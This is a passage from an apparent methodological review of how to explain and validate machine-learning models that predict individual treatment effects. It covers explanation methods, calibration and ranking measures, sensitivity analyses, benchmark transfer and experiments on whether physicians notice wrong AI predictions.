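The researchers trained several neural networks to predict effects and explained them with Integrated Gradients. This method moves a person's characteristics gradually from a baseline to their real values and credits each with its part in the change of the prediction. The score was the share of all credit, ignoring plus and minus signs, that went to true effect modifiers:

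Score = average of (Σ |aᵢ| over effect modifiers) / (Σ |aᵢ| over all characteristics)

Here aᵢ is the credit for characteristic i. Perfect explanations would score 1, and spreading the credit evenly would score about 0.4.

When effect modifiers were weak compared with prognostic factors, which researchers generally expect in practice, explanations of every type of model attributed less importance to the modifiers and more to the prognostic factors. Curved relationships caused a similar shift. The S-learner, a single network that treats the drug as another input, was the worst at finding modifiers, yet its predicted effects had the smallest error when the modifiers were weak. Its error was small because it predicted effects close to zero, which is nearly right when real differences are tiny, even though it had not learned which factors those differences depended on.

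Confounding also made the explanations worse, even though the data contained every confounder. The decline was largest when the people who would benefit most were also the most likely to get the treatment, which leaves little variation in the important characteristics within each treatment group. In this setting, CFR-Net, the black box that Kim and Bastani distilled, could lose much of its ability to find modifiers. The network makes treated and untreated people look alike, which here means discarding the characteristics that determine who benefits.

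These were neural networks from 2022, and a low score could reflect a fault in the explanation method or in the network. But the central problem remains that a method may estimate the CATE accurately without revealing which characteristics modify the effect, as *Causal Stability Selection* (2026) points out. That paper proposes selecting modifiers while limiting the expected number of false discoveries.

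Morzywołek and colleagues also look for evidence about people rather than about one fitted model, by testing whether a characteristic has any importance for anybody's effect. In simulations with five or ten characteristics and between 250 and 2,000 people, their test kept false positives under control but often missed real modifiers in small samples. An earlier method produced too many false positives in the same simulations. Correlation can still complicate the new test's results. In the simulations, a characteristic that is not in the formula for the effect counts as important on the Shapley measure if it is correlated with one that is. A doctor can take a positive result as evidence that the effect differs between people with different values of a characteristic, but she still has to work out why.

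### CODE-XAI: explanations of clinical trials

These explanations are better suited to trial data, because randomization removes confounding. CODE-XAI, a framework for explaining treatment-effect models, applies Shapley values to models trained on data from four large trials: one of a clot-dissolving drug for stroke (IST-3), one of tranexamic acid for bleeding after injury (CRASH-2), and two of intensive blood-pressure control (SPRINT and ACCORD).

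Its developers first found that a single model gave unreliable explanations. They trained the same network repeatedly from different random starting values and compared the resulting Shapley values on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. The similarity was between 0.13 and 0.21, so retraining the model could have given a doctor a quite different explanation. Averaging over several models raised the similarity to 0.6 for groups of 10 and 0.8 for groups of 20. However, all the models learn from the same patients, so a pattern that arose by chance in the trial can appear in all of them.

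To check the explanations, the developers compared their ranking of characteristics with the ranking by p-value in the trials' published subgroup analyses. The rank correlation was 0.8 for CRASH-2, 0.54 for IST-3, 0.6 for SPRINT and 0.05 for ACCORD, which had found no significant subgroup differences. In IST-3, the stroke trial, the top characteristic was stroke severity, in line with earlier research. This agreement is encouraging but not independent, because the subgroup analyses and the models used the same patients, and chance patterns in those patients' data would affect both.

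CODE-XAI's developers also used it to explain why two trials of intensive blood-pressure control disagreed. The treatment reduced deaths and cardiovascular events in SPRINT, which excluded people with diabetes, but showed no significant benefit in ACCORD, whose patients all had type 2 diabetes. When the developers explained the ACCORD predictions relative to a SPRINT patient instead of the average ACCORD patient, blood glucose became prominent. They concluded that CODE-XAI had identified the probable reason for the disagreement.

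The evidence that glucose explains the model's lower score in ACCORD than in SPRINT is thin. A Shapley value grows with a patient's distance from the comparison patient, and people with and without diabetes differ in glucose by definition. The developers then removed ACCORD patients with glucose above 300 mg/dL, the highest value in SPRINT, and a score for the benefit of treating patients in order of predicted effect rose by 39.5%. But that was a rise from 0.0038 to about 0.0053, which closed about 2% of the gap to SPRINT's score of 0.075.

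CODE-XAI did better with tranexamic acid. In records of patients who got the drug before reaching hospital, it identified age as a new influence on the drug's effect. The results of PATCH, a later randomized trial in that setting, also pointed to age. This agreement with a separate trial is stronger evidence than agreement with subgroups from the same trial.

### DISCRET: predictions made from the explanation

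One complaint about post hoc explanations is that two patients can get the same explanation but different predictions. *DISCRET* (Wu, Keoliya and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by computing the prediction from the explanation. For each patient, a neural network generates a short rule that the patient satisfies, such as "the infant weighs at most 1.5 kg and the mother is 19 or younger." The system finds everyone in the database who satisfies the rule and predicts the patient's treatment effect as the average outcome of the treated minus that of the untreated.

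In DISCRET, the same rule always retrieves the same people, so it always gives the same prediction. In the tests, this consistency was close to 100%, while popular post hoc methods applied to a black box usually scored very low. A doctor can therefore tell what the prediction is based on, and can look at the retrieved patients and count how many were treated. But the rule doesn't show why the network chose those characteristics over others, and the doctor may see a new rule with every patient.

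On the infant-health data, the error on new cases was 0.150, compared with 0.240 for a causal forest and 0.138 for TransTEE, the best black box. These figures measure the error in the *average* effect. A model can get the average right while predicting the same effect for everybody, so the figures are little help in judging whether the rules find the right subgroups.

Two features of the training raise the same doubt. The true effects are unavailable, so the system rewards rules that predict observed outcomes well, and such rules may simply describe prognosis. Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the error in the predicted effects shrinks to zero. However, the proof assumes outcomes of the form

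y = f(x) + c·t + noise

where c is a constant. The treatment has the same effect on everybody in this formula, so there are no effect modifiers to find.

Consistency doesn't protect against confounding either. If severity is missing from the records, the same rule gives the same wrong effect every time.

### What a degree adds to income in Australia

A case study of education in Australia applies several explanation tools to a model that estimates how much a bachelor's degree adds to annual income, compared with finishing only high school. The model is a causal forest of 50,000 trees, trained on national household survey data covering 7,874 people and 33 characteristics, most of them about family background. It estimated an average effect of 20,455 Australian dollars, with a standard error of 2,001.

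Date of birth ranked highest by Shapley value, and younger people gained less from a degree. Men gained more than women, and people whose fathers had high-status jobs seemed to gain less. The researchers found the full chart overwhelming and were not sure that the method suits a causal forest, which uses its trees to decide which people are similar enough to compare, whereas an ordinary random forest averages its trees' predictions. The calculation also took so long that they had to explain a smaller forest of 1,000 trees in different software.

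A simpler measure counts how often the forest splits on each characteristic, giving more weight to splits near the top of a tree. The top ten characteristics accounted for 76% of the weighted splits. This list is harder to over-interpret, partly because it doesn't show whether a characteristic raises or lowers the effect. When the researchers fitted a straight-line summary to several of the leading characteristics, only date of birth was statistically significant. This has at least two possible explanations: older graduates have had longer to profit from their degrees, or a degree is worth less now that more people have one. A government deciding whether to expand universities would need to know which is right, since only the second suggests that today's students will gain less over their whole careers.

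Reducing the large forest to a single tree made the model readable, but the tree's estimate for a person differed from the forest's by an average of 107% of the forest's estimate. A distilled tree's estimates were much closer to the large forest's, with a difference between those of a 100-tree forest and a 1,000-tree forest.

The researchers then ran refutation tests, which check the estimation rather than the explanation. When they shuffled who had a degree, so that the true effect was zero, the forest estimated almost no effect. When they shuffled incomes instead, the average effect was again not significant, but the predicted effects still varied with whether people really had a degree. The researchers saw this as a possible sign that the analysis had not fully separated the effect of a degree from the characteristics of people who get one, though their estimator can tolerate some errors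 of this type. This possible problem had not been apparent from any of the explanations.

Passing the first of these tests provides little assurance. If an analyst shuffled the drug assignments among the 2,000 patients with no record of severity, about 18.8% would die in each group and the estimated effect would be zero, as it should be. But shuffling also breaks the link between severity and treatment, which remains in the unshuffled data, so the estimate from those data would still be +12.

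### Do explanations create false assurance?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, warn that existing techniques can fail in ways that matter for decisions about individual patients. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, by Babic and colleagues (2021), cautions against requiring explanations of medical black boxes, since that currently means requiring post hoc ones. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes Babic and colleagues, who call the result "ersatz understanding" because the black box still makes the decision while people wrongly feel that they understand it better.

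Explanations are easily read as causal, and this danger is greater when a model predicts treatment effects than when it predicts risks. *To explain or not to explain?* notes that clinicians may assume causality when an explanation reflects only correlation. That mistake is more understandable when a doctor reads that the acute ward contributes −2.4 points to a treatment effect than when they read that it contributes to a risk score, because a treatment effect is itself a causal quantity.

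Developers have answered part of this criticism. DISCRET removes the gap between explanation and prediction, and CODE-XAI's averaging makes explanations much less arbitrary. Crabbé and colleagues use explanations to compare models, which helps identify those that tend to mistake prognosis for benefit before anyone relies on them. They also see a use in drug development, where a list of likely modifiers can help a company choose patients for the next trial. A wrong guess wastes money and time, but the trial will expose it. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, revisit the doubts about reliability and still defend the field. However, explanations are still not evidence that a confounded effect is real.

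Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous validation inside and outside the hospital that built a model, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. This is good advice for a model that predicts risk, but it may not be enough for one that predicts treatment effects, because without a randomized trial, a second hospital's records may have the same confounding as the first's. Durán and Jongsma's appeal to reliability has the same problem.

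The critics are right that nobody should accept a predicted effect because its explanation looks sensible, but explanations can still help people find problems in the data. The Australian researchers point out that a characteristic measured after treatment should appear near the top of the list if it distorts the results, and that the absence of a characteristic that ought to matter may reveal an error in the data. A doctor who sees "ward" at the top can consider how the patients there differ. If she says they are sicker, the analyst learns that the data lack a measure of how ill patients are.

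## Which checks can be made with data instead of by reading the model?

A hospital can test predicted effects without reading the model. The best data come from a randomized trial whose patients were not in the training data. Randomization removes confounding, so an analyst can group the patients by predicted benefit and compare each group's average prediction with the difference in death rates between its treated and control patients.

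The table shows results for an invented trial of 4,000 patients, with 500 treated and 500 untreated in each quarter. A gain is a fall in the death rate, so a gain of 8 percentage points is an effect of −8.

| Quarter, by predicted gain | Predicted gain | Deaths, untreated | Deaths, treated | Observed gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 8 | 20% | 17% | 3 | −1.8 to 7.8 |
| Second | 5 | 18% | 14% | 4 | −0.5 to 8.5 |
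| Third | 3 | 14% | 11% | 3 | −1.1 to 7.1 |
| Lowest | 0 | 10% | 8% | 2 | −1.5 to 5.5 |
| All patients | 4 | 15.5% | 12.5% | 3 | 0.9 to 5.1 |

In the top quarter, the interval includes zero and narrowly excludes the predicted gain of 8 points. The drug may do nothing for these patients, or it may help them almost as much as the model predicted. The narrow miss is also weak evidence against the model, because with four groups there is a 19% chance that at least one interval will miss a correct prediction.

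A clearer answer would require a much larger trial. If the true gain in the top quarter is 3 points, the trial needs about 1,300 patients per arm in that quarter, or more than 10,000 in total, to have even a 50% chance of excluding zero.

### Calibration of effects

A model's predicted effects are calibrated if people with a predicted gain of z gain z on average. The usual check is a calibration curve, which plots observed gains against predicted ones. A calibrated model's points lie close to the diagonal. However, the curve's shape depends on how many groups the analyst divides people into or how heavily the analyst smooths the data.

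Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues (2026), in *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects*, avoid both choices. They put the patients in order from the smallest predicted gain to the largest and add them one at a time. After the first k patients, they calculate

error so far = k × (death rate of the untreated − death rate of the treated) − sum of the k predicted gains

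For a calibrated model, this total fluctuates randomly around zero. In the invented trial, it is +20 deaths prevented after the lowest quarter, +20 after the second, +10 after the third and −40 at the end. A total that rises and then falls is typical of a model that exaggerates the differences between patients by underestimating small gains and overestimating large ones.

Their preferred test has two parts. The first checks whether the path ends too far from zero, which would mean the average prediction is wrong. The second checks whether the path strays too far from a straight line between its two ends.

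They tried the method on GUSTO-I, a trial that compared two clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. They trained one model on 13,342 patients from outside the United States and another on a random tenth of those patients, then tested both on 17,168 American patients. The model with less training data showed the rise and fall clearly, with a p-value below 0.0001.

For the other model, the p-values were about 0.06, and the researchers considered the results compatible with calibration. But its predictions were about half a percentage point too low on average, and the average benefit in these patients was only 1.2 points. On a tenth of the American patients, its largest cumulative error was nearly 2 points, yet the p-values were 0.4 and 0.5. Sadatsafavi and colleagues warn against concluding from a high p-value in a modest sample that a model is calibrated. In their simulations, the tests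 worked well with 10,000 people, detected pronounced errors with 2,500 and had little power with 500. So far the method covers only randomized data and yes-or-no outcomes.

Calibration also misses two kinds of fault. First, a model that predicts the average effect for everybody is perfectly calibrated but can't help a doctor choose between patients. Second, errors can cancel out, so a model that predicts a gain of 5 points for both men and women can still look calibrated when men gain 10 and women gain nothing. As a partial remedy, Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest sorting the patients by another characteristic, such as age, and repeating the calculation.

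### Sorted groups and the slope test

*Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) calls the observed gains in the four quarters "sorted group average treatment effects". In one of its simulations, the treatment had no effect on anybody, but a random forest's average predictions still differed widely between groups. The estimates from comparing treated and untreated people were always closer to the truth than these averages.

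The groups' measured effects don't have to follow the predicted order. In the invented trial, the second quarter gained more than the first. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) gives a way to calculate the uncertainty in these effects without assuming that they rise from group to group.

Analysts with only one trial can train the model on part of the data and test it on the rest, but a different random split may give a different answer. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) provides the statistical theory for combining results from many splits. It also describes how to compare the characteristics of the groups with the largest and smallest effects. If the group with the largest effects contains mostly severe cases, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense without knowing the model's rule.

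The best linear predictor test, also from the 2017 paper, summarizes the comparison in one number, the slope of the true effects against the predicted ones:

β = Cov(τ(X), τ̂(X)) / Var(τ̂(X))

An analyst can estimate the slope β from a trial without knowing τ, by testing whether treatment makes more difference to people with larger predicted effects. A slope of 1 means the predicted differences are about the right size, and a slope of 0 means they are not linearly related to the real ones. In the invented trial, the slope across the four quarters is 0.15, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.9. The predicted differences are therefore too large, and they may not reflect any real ones.

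An error that is the same for everybody does not change the slope. A model that overpredicts every gain by 5 points still has a slope of 1, so an analyst also needs to compare the average prediction with the average effect.

### Measures of ranking

A hospital with too little of a drug for everyone may only need to know who would benefit most. Rank-weighted average treatment effects, from *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021), measure how well a model puts people in order. For each fraction u of the patients, one calculates

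TOC(u) = average gain in the top u − average gain in everybody

and then takes a weighted average over all values of u. One version gives extra weight to the patients at the very top, while another, the Qini coefficient, gives more weight to larger fractions.

In the invented trial, the model's predictions imply that treating the top quarter would gain 4 points more per patient than treating people at random, but the observed advantage is zero. For the top half, the predicted advantage is 2.5 points and the observed advantage is 0.5.

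These measures use only the order of the predictions. If a programming error multiplied every predicted gain by ten, the score would stay the same, but a doctor who used those predictions to tell a patient how much the drug would help him would be badly wrong. A score near zero can mean either that the model ranked the patients badly or that the drug helps everyone equally.

Medical researchers often use the C-for-benefit instead, which David van Klaveren and colleagues proposed in 2018. An analyst pairs each treated patient with a similar untreated one. A pair's observed benefit is +1 if only the untreated patient died, −1 if only the treated patient died, and 0 otherwise. *Performance metrics for models designed to predict treatment effect* defines the C-for-benefit as the probability that, of two pairs with different observed benefits, the pair with the larger observed benefit also has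 the larger predicted benefit. A model that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and the maximum is 1.

Even a perfect model can score close to 0.5, because chance strongly influences who dies in each pair. For the hypothetical drug from the earlier sections, a model that predicted the exact effects of −10 and −2 points would score only about 0.55 if the analyst paired patients by severity.

*Methodological concerns about "concordance-statistic for benefit" as a measure of discrimination* (Xia, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023) shows that the best possible predictor can have a C-for-benefit below 0.5. In its hypothetical example, an operation benefits 74% of patients with low-grade tumours, harms 25% and makes no difference to 1%. For high-grade tumours, the figures are 68%, 14% and 18%. High-grade patients gain slightly more on average (0.54 against 0.49), so the best possible predictor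 ranks them higher. But a randomly chosen low-grade patient gains more than a randomly chosen high-grade patient 23.8% of the time, and less 22.2% of the time. The C-for-benefit counts how often one patient gains more than another and ignores how much more, so the best possible predictor scores 0.491.

The score also depends on how the two potential outcomes are related within the same person, which no data can show, and on how the analyst forms the pairs. When Xia and colleagues compared pairing by characteristics with pairing by predicted benefit, the scores usually differed by less than 0.05, but the largest difference was 0.25. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* also criticizes the measure because what it estimates is not clearly defined.

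Another index, C_b, avoids pairing. *Evaluating treatment benefit predictors using observational data* defines it using a scenario in which a doctor can treat only one of two randomly chosen patients. With the hypothetical drug, choosing at random gives an average gain of 6 points, and choosing the patient with the larger predicted gain gives an average of 8, so C_b is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25.

### Seventeen methods on two stroke trials

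*Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2026) applied checks like these to two large trials of aspirin given soon after a stroke, the International Stroke Trial (19,435 patients) and the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial (21,106 patients). The researchers trained 17 kinds of effect model, from logistic regression to neural networks, and tested each on held-out patients from the same trial and on patients from the other trial.

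None of the methods was consistently reliable in either test. Differences in effect that the models estimated from the training data did not appear in the held-out patients, even those from the same trial. Most models had initially looked consistent because the spread of their predicted effects was similar in the training and test data. A similar spread shows that a model behaves the same way on new patients, but not that its predictions are correct.

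One of their measures compares a model's errors with those of simply using the average effect for everyone:

1 − (average gap between predicted and observed effects) / (average gap between the overall effect and observed effects)

A perfect model scores 1. In the invented trial, the average gaps across the four quarters are 2 points and 0.5 points, so the score is −3. A doctor would do better to ignore the model and quote every patient the average gain of 3 points.

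Aspirin prevented only about 13 deaths or cases of dependency per 1,000 stroke patients, so the real differences in its effect between patients may have been too small for any method to find. The stroke results therefore don't show that effect models always fail. But the models predicted that aspirin would help some patients and not others, and a doctor who saw only those predictions might have withheld aspirin from people it would have helped.

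### Checks without a trial

Many hospitals have no suitable trial and must use ordinary records. An analyst can still sort patients into groups by predicted effect, but a comparison of raw death rates would be confounded. If ignorability and overlap hold, she can instead average Γ, the doubly robust score that developers use to build policy trees, within each group.

The score is useful only when averaged over many patients. Suppose a severely ill patient has a 50% chance of getting the hypothetical drug, which lowers his risk of death from 40% to 30%. Even if the analyst knows these numbers exactly, the patient's score is +130 points if he gets the drug and dies, and −70 if he gets it and lives. Without the drug, it is −130 if he dies and +70 if he lives. The average over many such patients is −10, the drug's true effect. Poor overlap makes individual scores more extreme. If his chance of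 getting the drug were 2%, a death with the drug would score about +3,500 points.

Comparing two models is easier than measuring the error of one. Guo and colleagues build on a measure called relative error, the difference between two models' mean squared errors:

E[τ̂₁² − τ̂₂² − 2(τ̂₁ − τ̂₂)τ]

Subtracting one model's error from the other's cancels the unknown τ², which appears in both, and leaves τ only in a simpler term that is less sensitive to estimation errors. Suppose one model predicts −6 points for everybody and another predicts zero. The first model's error minus the second's is then 36 + 12 × (average effect). With the true average of −6, the difference is −36, so the model that predicts −6 is better. Guo and colleagues designed their version to work even if the outcome models are wrong, provided that the propensity model is accurate enough.

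These checks still assume ignorability. If the hospital didn't record severity, the estimated average effect would be +12 and the formula would give +180, so the analyst would choose the worse model. Even a correct comparison shows only which model is better, and both may be too inaccurate to use.

Agreement between models is even weaker evidence, because models trained on the same records may share the same confounding. *GeoACE* (Haghpanah Jahromi, Taheri and Azimifar, 2026) combines five effect models designed for different patterns of data, and it states that weighting the models does not repair unmeasured confounding. If several models trained on the same records predict very different effects for a patient, however, at least some of them must be wrong.

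#### Sensitivity analysis

A common measure of how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Here RR is the risk ratio, or its inverse if the ratio is below 1. In the records of the 2,000 patients, 24.8% of the treated and 12.8% of the untreated died, so RR is 1.94 and E is about 3.3. A hidden confounder could explain the apparent harm if it were 3.3 times as common among treated patients and made death 3.3 times as likely. Severe illness exceeds both figures, since it was four times as common among the treated, and untreated severe cases were nearly seven times as likely to die as untreated mild ones.

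Calculating the E-value doesn't require assuming ignorability, but someone who knows the hospital must judge whether such a confounder is plausible. The E-value also measures only how strong a confounder would have to be to explain the whole effect, and a much weaker one can change a decision. In the example where confounding halved the drug's apparent benefit from 6 points to 3, severe cases made up 55% of treated patients and 45% of untreated ones, a ratio of only 1.2.

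#### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but that the suspected confounders can. If the treatment seems to affect it anyway, something is wrong with the comparison. In 2006 Lisa Jackson and colleagues reported that older Americans vaccinated against flu were less than half as likely as unvaccinated ones to die before the flu season began. The vaccine could hardly have prevented those deaths, so healthier people must have been more likely to get vaccinated.

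An analyst can test an effect model by training it on a negative control outcome, which the treatment is assumed not to affect, and checking whether the predicted effects are close to zero. She must also assume that this outcome shares the important confounders with the real one, so an estimate of zero is only partly reassuring. Kidney disease, for example, might affect who gets a drug and who dies from heart failure but not the control outcome, in which case the test wouldn't detect the confounding.

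#### Comparison with a published trial

Even if nobody can run a new trial, an earlier one may have measured the treatment's average effect. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that hormone therapy after menopause protected women against heart disease. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomized trial, found more heart disease among women who took the combined hormones.

For a fair comparison, the analyst has to average the model's predictions over patients like those in the trial and assume that any remaining differences in patients, treatment or outcome measurement don't change the effect. The trial also has to be precise enough to rule out wrong predictions. A trial of the hypothetical drug with 2,000 patients would give a 95% interval of about −9.5 to −2.5 points, which easily rules out a predicted effect of +12 but not the confounded estimate of −3.

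A model can match the measured average effect and still be wrong about the effects for different patients, though published results for subgroups can help check these. Even a perfect trial can't test a model's estimate of the share of patients whom a treatment harms.

*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) proposes simulating each patient with and without treatment, then comparing the simulation for the treatment the patient received with the actual outcome. This check also assumes that a simulator that is accurate for one treatment is accurate for the other. If the records are confounded, a simulator can match the outcomes of both the treated and untreated groups perfectly and still get the drug's effect wrong.

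### Do results on simulated benchmarks carry over?

Researchers who develop effect models usually test them on semi-simulated data, which combine data on real people with simulated outcomes, as in the infant-health benchmark. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) examined whether the methods that do best on such benchmarks also do best on real data. It compared 19 methods on 112 semi-simulated data sets and five real ones, which ranged from 747 people to nearly 14 million.

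The methods' rankings on semi-simulated data did not carry over reliably to real data. The X-learner, which fills in each person's missing outcome, and DragonNet, a neural network, had the best average ranks on semi-simulated data. The DR-learner and the R-learner, which model both the outcomes and who gets the treatment, had the best average ranks on real data. One advertising data set had real and semi-simulated versions that differed only in the outcomes, with the same people and treatments. Several methods did well on both versions, but the best one changed.

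Panagopoulos also found that different measures favoured different methods on the same semi-simulated data. The method with the lowest root PEHE had an average rank of only 10th to 13th on three ranking measures. He concludes that researchers should not rely on PEHE and similar scores alone.

However, root PEHE on simulated data is the true error, so this disagreement may also point to a weakness in the ranking measures. These measures compare the raw outcomes of treated and untreated people, which confounding can bias. Most of the semi-simulated data sets are versions of the infant-health benchmark, whose designer left out some of the treated children to create confounding. The ranking measures did not agree closely with each other either. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, their average agreement was 0.36, compared with 0.26 between ranking measures and those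 that use the simulated truth.

Panagopoulos acknowledges that the real data sets cannot show which method is closest to the true effects. But his results are a good reason not to choose a hospital's model by its benchmark ranking. They also leave open whether distillation would improve trees on real patients as much as it did in Kim and Bastani's simulations.

### Selecting only the predictions with controlled error

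A hospital doesn't have to act on every prediction. Lu, Chi and Zhang (2026), in *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictors*, try to select the patients whose predicted effects are accurate enough to use. The hospital chooses a tolerance, such as 3 percentage points, and the proportion of selected predictions that may miss it, such as 10%. The method then works as follows:

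1. Train the effect model on one part of the data, together with models of the outcomes, the propensity scores and the noise in Γ.
2. On a second part, take the squared gap between each predicted effect and Γ, and subtract some or all of the estimated noise. Train another model to predict the remaining error from a patient's characteristics.
3. On a third part, see how often patients with apparently large errors receive low error scores. Use this to set the cut-off for new patients.

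Subtracting the noise matters because the expected squared gap is the true squared error plus the variance of Γ, which can be much larger than the error. In simulations and on two semi-simulated benchmarks, this method selected more of the accurate predictions than simpler methods did, with a similar proportion of mistakes. On real data from a job-training programme, the researchers could not measure the mistakes because the true effects are unknown.

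The guarantee assumes ignorability, overlap and new patients who resemble those in the third part of the data. It also applies only to very large samples. The researchers' bound on the extra error shrinks to zero only if the third part contains far more than m² × log m patients, where m is the number of new patients. For 100 new patients, that means far more than 46,000.

The method also has to sort patients correctly by whether their errors are large or small, which is difficult when the outcome is death. Suppose the model's predictions are perfect in the example of the severe cases with a 50% chance of treatment. Subtracting all of the noise would still leave a large apparent error for every patient who died and none for any patient who survived. Lu and colleagues recommend adjusting how much noise to subtract, but no single amount would label every patient in this example correctly unless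 it removed all the apparent errors, including real ones.

### Which faults the data can expose

Whether a check finds a fault depends as much on the data as on the measure. The table covers some faults that could lead a hospital to treat the wrong patients.

| Fault | Can a held-out trial expose it? | Can ordinary records expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated differences between patients | Yes, with enough patients | Yes, if ignorability holds |
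| Hidden confounding | Yes, if the error is large enough | Sometimes, with a negative control or a published trial |
| Poor overlap | Yes, if the trial included such patients | Yes, from the propensity scores |
| Deaths missing from the records | Only if the trial counted deaths another way | Only by comparison with another source |
| A different effect in a new hospital | Only with trial patients from that hospital | Rarely |
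| A wrong effect in a very small group | No | No |

Data checks are better than expert reading at finding errors in the size of an effect, such as a predicted gain of 8 points when the real gain is 3. But a trial can share a fault with the model. For example, if the trial's staff counted deaths from the same incomplete records that the model learned from, the trial would seem to confirm the model's error. Someone who knows how the hospital records deaths would have to point this out.

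Without a trial, experts also have to supply the assumptions behind the checks. A doctor can suggest an outcome that the drug couldn't affect, or say whether a confounder as strong as the E-value is likely. She can also judge whether a published trial used the drug the way her hospital does.

For very small groups, expert knowledge may be the only check available. Suppose a trial includes 20 severely ill patients with kidney failure, half of whom get the drug. The 95% interval for its effect on them would extend about 40 percentage points on either side of the estimate, so almost any prediction would fall within it. A pharmacologist who knows that the drug leaves the body through the kidneys would have good reason to question a large predicted benefit.

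## Do experts notice when a predicted treatment effect is wrong?

The most direct evidence suggests that doctors often don't notice when a predicted treatment effect is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI system had supposedly classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to a new drug, in effect predicting a large or small treatment effect. The labels were wrong because the drug worked equally well for everybody, and the physicians could have seen this from the results of their own decisions.

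Each physician saw 60 patients in random order, 30 with each label. For each one, she decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had healed. At the end, she rated the drug's effectiveness for each label from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective). The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference between the percentages of patients who healed with and without the drug. They ran one experiment with 105 physicians and a drug that worked, and another with 118 different physicians and a drug that did nothing.

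| | Working drug, high label | Working drug, low label | Useless drug, high label | Useless drug, low label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healed with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Healed without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of patients whom physicians treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug much more often to the high-sensitivity group and rated it about 20 points more effective for that group. In the second experiment, they also came to believe that an ineffective drug worked. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern a year earlier among anonymous internet users, so medical training seems to have done little to prevent this error.

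### Why the physicians did not learn from the results

Physicians who followed the labels also made them look more accurate. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients in the high-sensitivity group and 17 of the 30 in the low-sensitivity group. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the high-sensitivity group would heal, compared with 48% of the low-sensitivity group. The difference arose because the physician treated one group more often, but if she compared only the two groups' healing rates, she would conclude that the labels were right. To find the mistake, she would have to compare treated and untreated patients within each group.

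Her choices also determined how much evidence she had for that comparison. If she gave the drug to only three patients in the low-sensitivity group, about two would heal, but three patients are too few to show that the drug works as well in that group as in the other. The average physician left only about three high-sensitivity patients untreated, so she had little idea how that group fared without the drug. If she had followed the prediction completely, treating everyone in the high-sensitivity group and nobody in the other, there would have been no overlap between treated and untreated patients, and she could never have discovered that the labels were wrong.

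It is therefore hard to blame an individual physician for believing the labels. With one physician's 60 results and the average treatment rates, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' estimated effects is about 29 percentage points. Even a statistician could not have used those results to rule out a real difference of 18.5 points, the gap between the average ratings.

The physicians' belief in a useless drug is harder to excuse. The average physician in the second experiment left 19 low-sensitivity patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them heal without the drug. Over all 60 patients, the standard error of the drug's estimated effect is about 12 points, so the average rating of 57 is too large for chance to explain easily. Some physicians may have understood the scale differently from the researchers. In both experiments, the rating for the high-sensitivity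 group was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who healed. Physicians may have rated the drug by how many treated patients healed, without subtracting those who would have healed anyway.

Physicians who gave the useless drug to more low-sensitivity patients also rated it as more effective for those patients (correlation 0.57). Giving more doses may have strengthened their belief in the drug, because each dose was another chance to see a treated patient recover. But physicians who already believed in the drug may also have given more doses, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

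Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have had good reason to defer to the system. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Nor did the researchers tell them whether anyone had validated the system. Vinas and colleagues still argue that the final ratings should have reflected the recoveries more closely. The researchers recruited participants online and relied on their word that they were doctors.

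The physicians also got no explanation of the labels and knew nothing about the patients except the name of the disease, so they couldn't check a model against their own knowledge, as Kim and Bastani want experts to do. The experiments test only whether doctors learn from outcomes. In some ways the task was easier than hospital work, because results arrived at once and hidden differences in severity didn't affect who got the drug.

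### Advice about real treatments

Doctors know much more about real diseases, and three other studies examined how they respond to advice about treating them. The doctors mostly saw a recommended drug or dose rather than a predicted effect, so these studies are a less direct test of whether experts notice a wrong prediction.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. For some of the 16 cases, they got no advice. For others, they saw the doses other doctors had prescribed, a suggestion from a system called the AI Clinician, or the same suggestion with a list of the characteristics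 that had influenced it most. The AI Clinician was trained on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients.

The AI's suggestions shifted doctors' fluid doses up or down by an average of 90 millilitres an hour. Adding explanations made no substantial difference, with an average shift of 85. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted the dose by 70, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. The results for vasopressors were similar.

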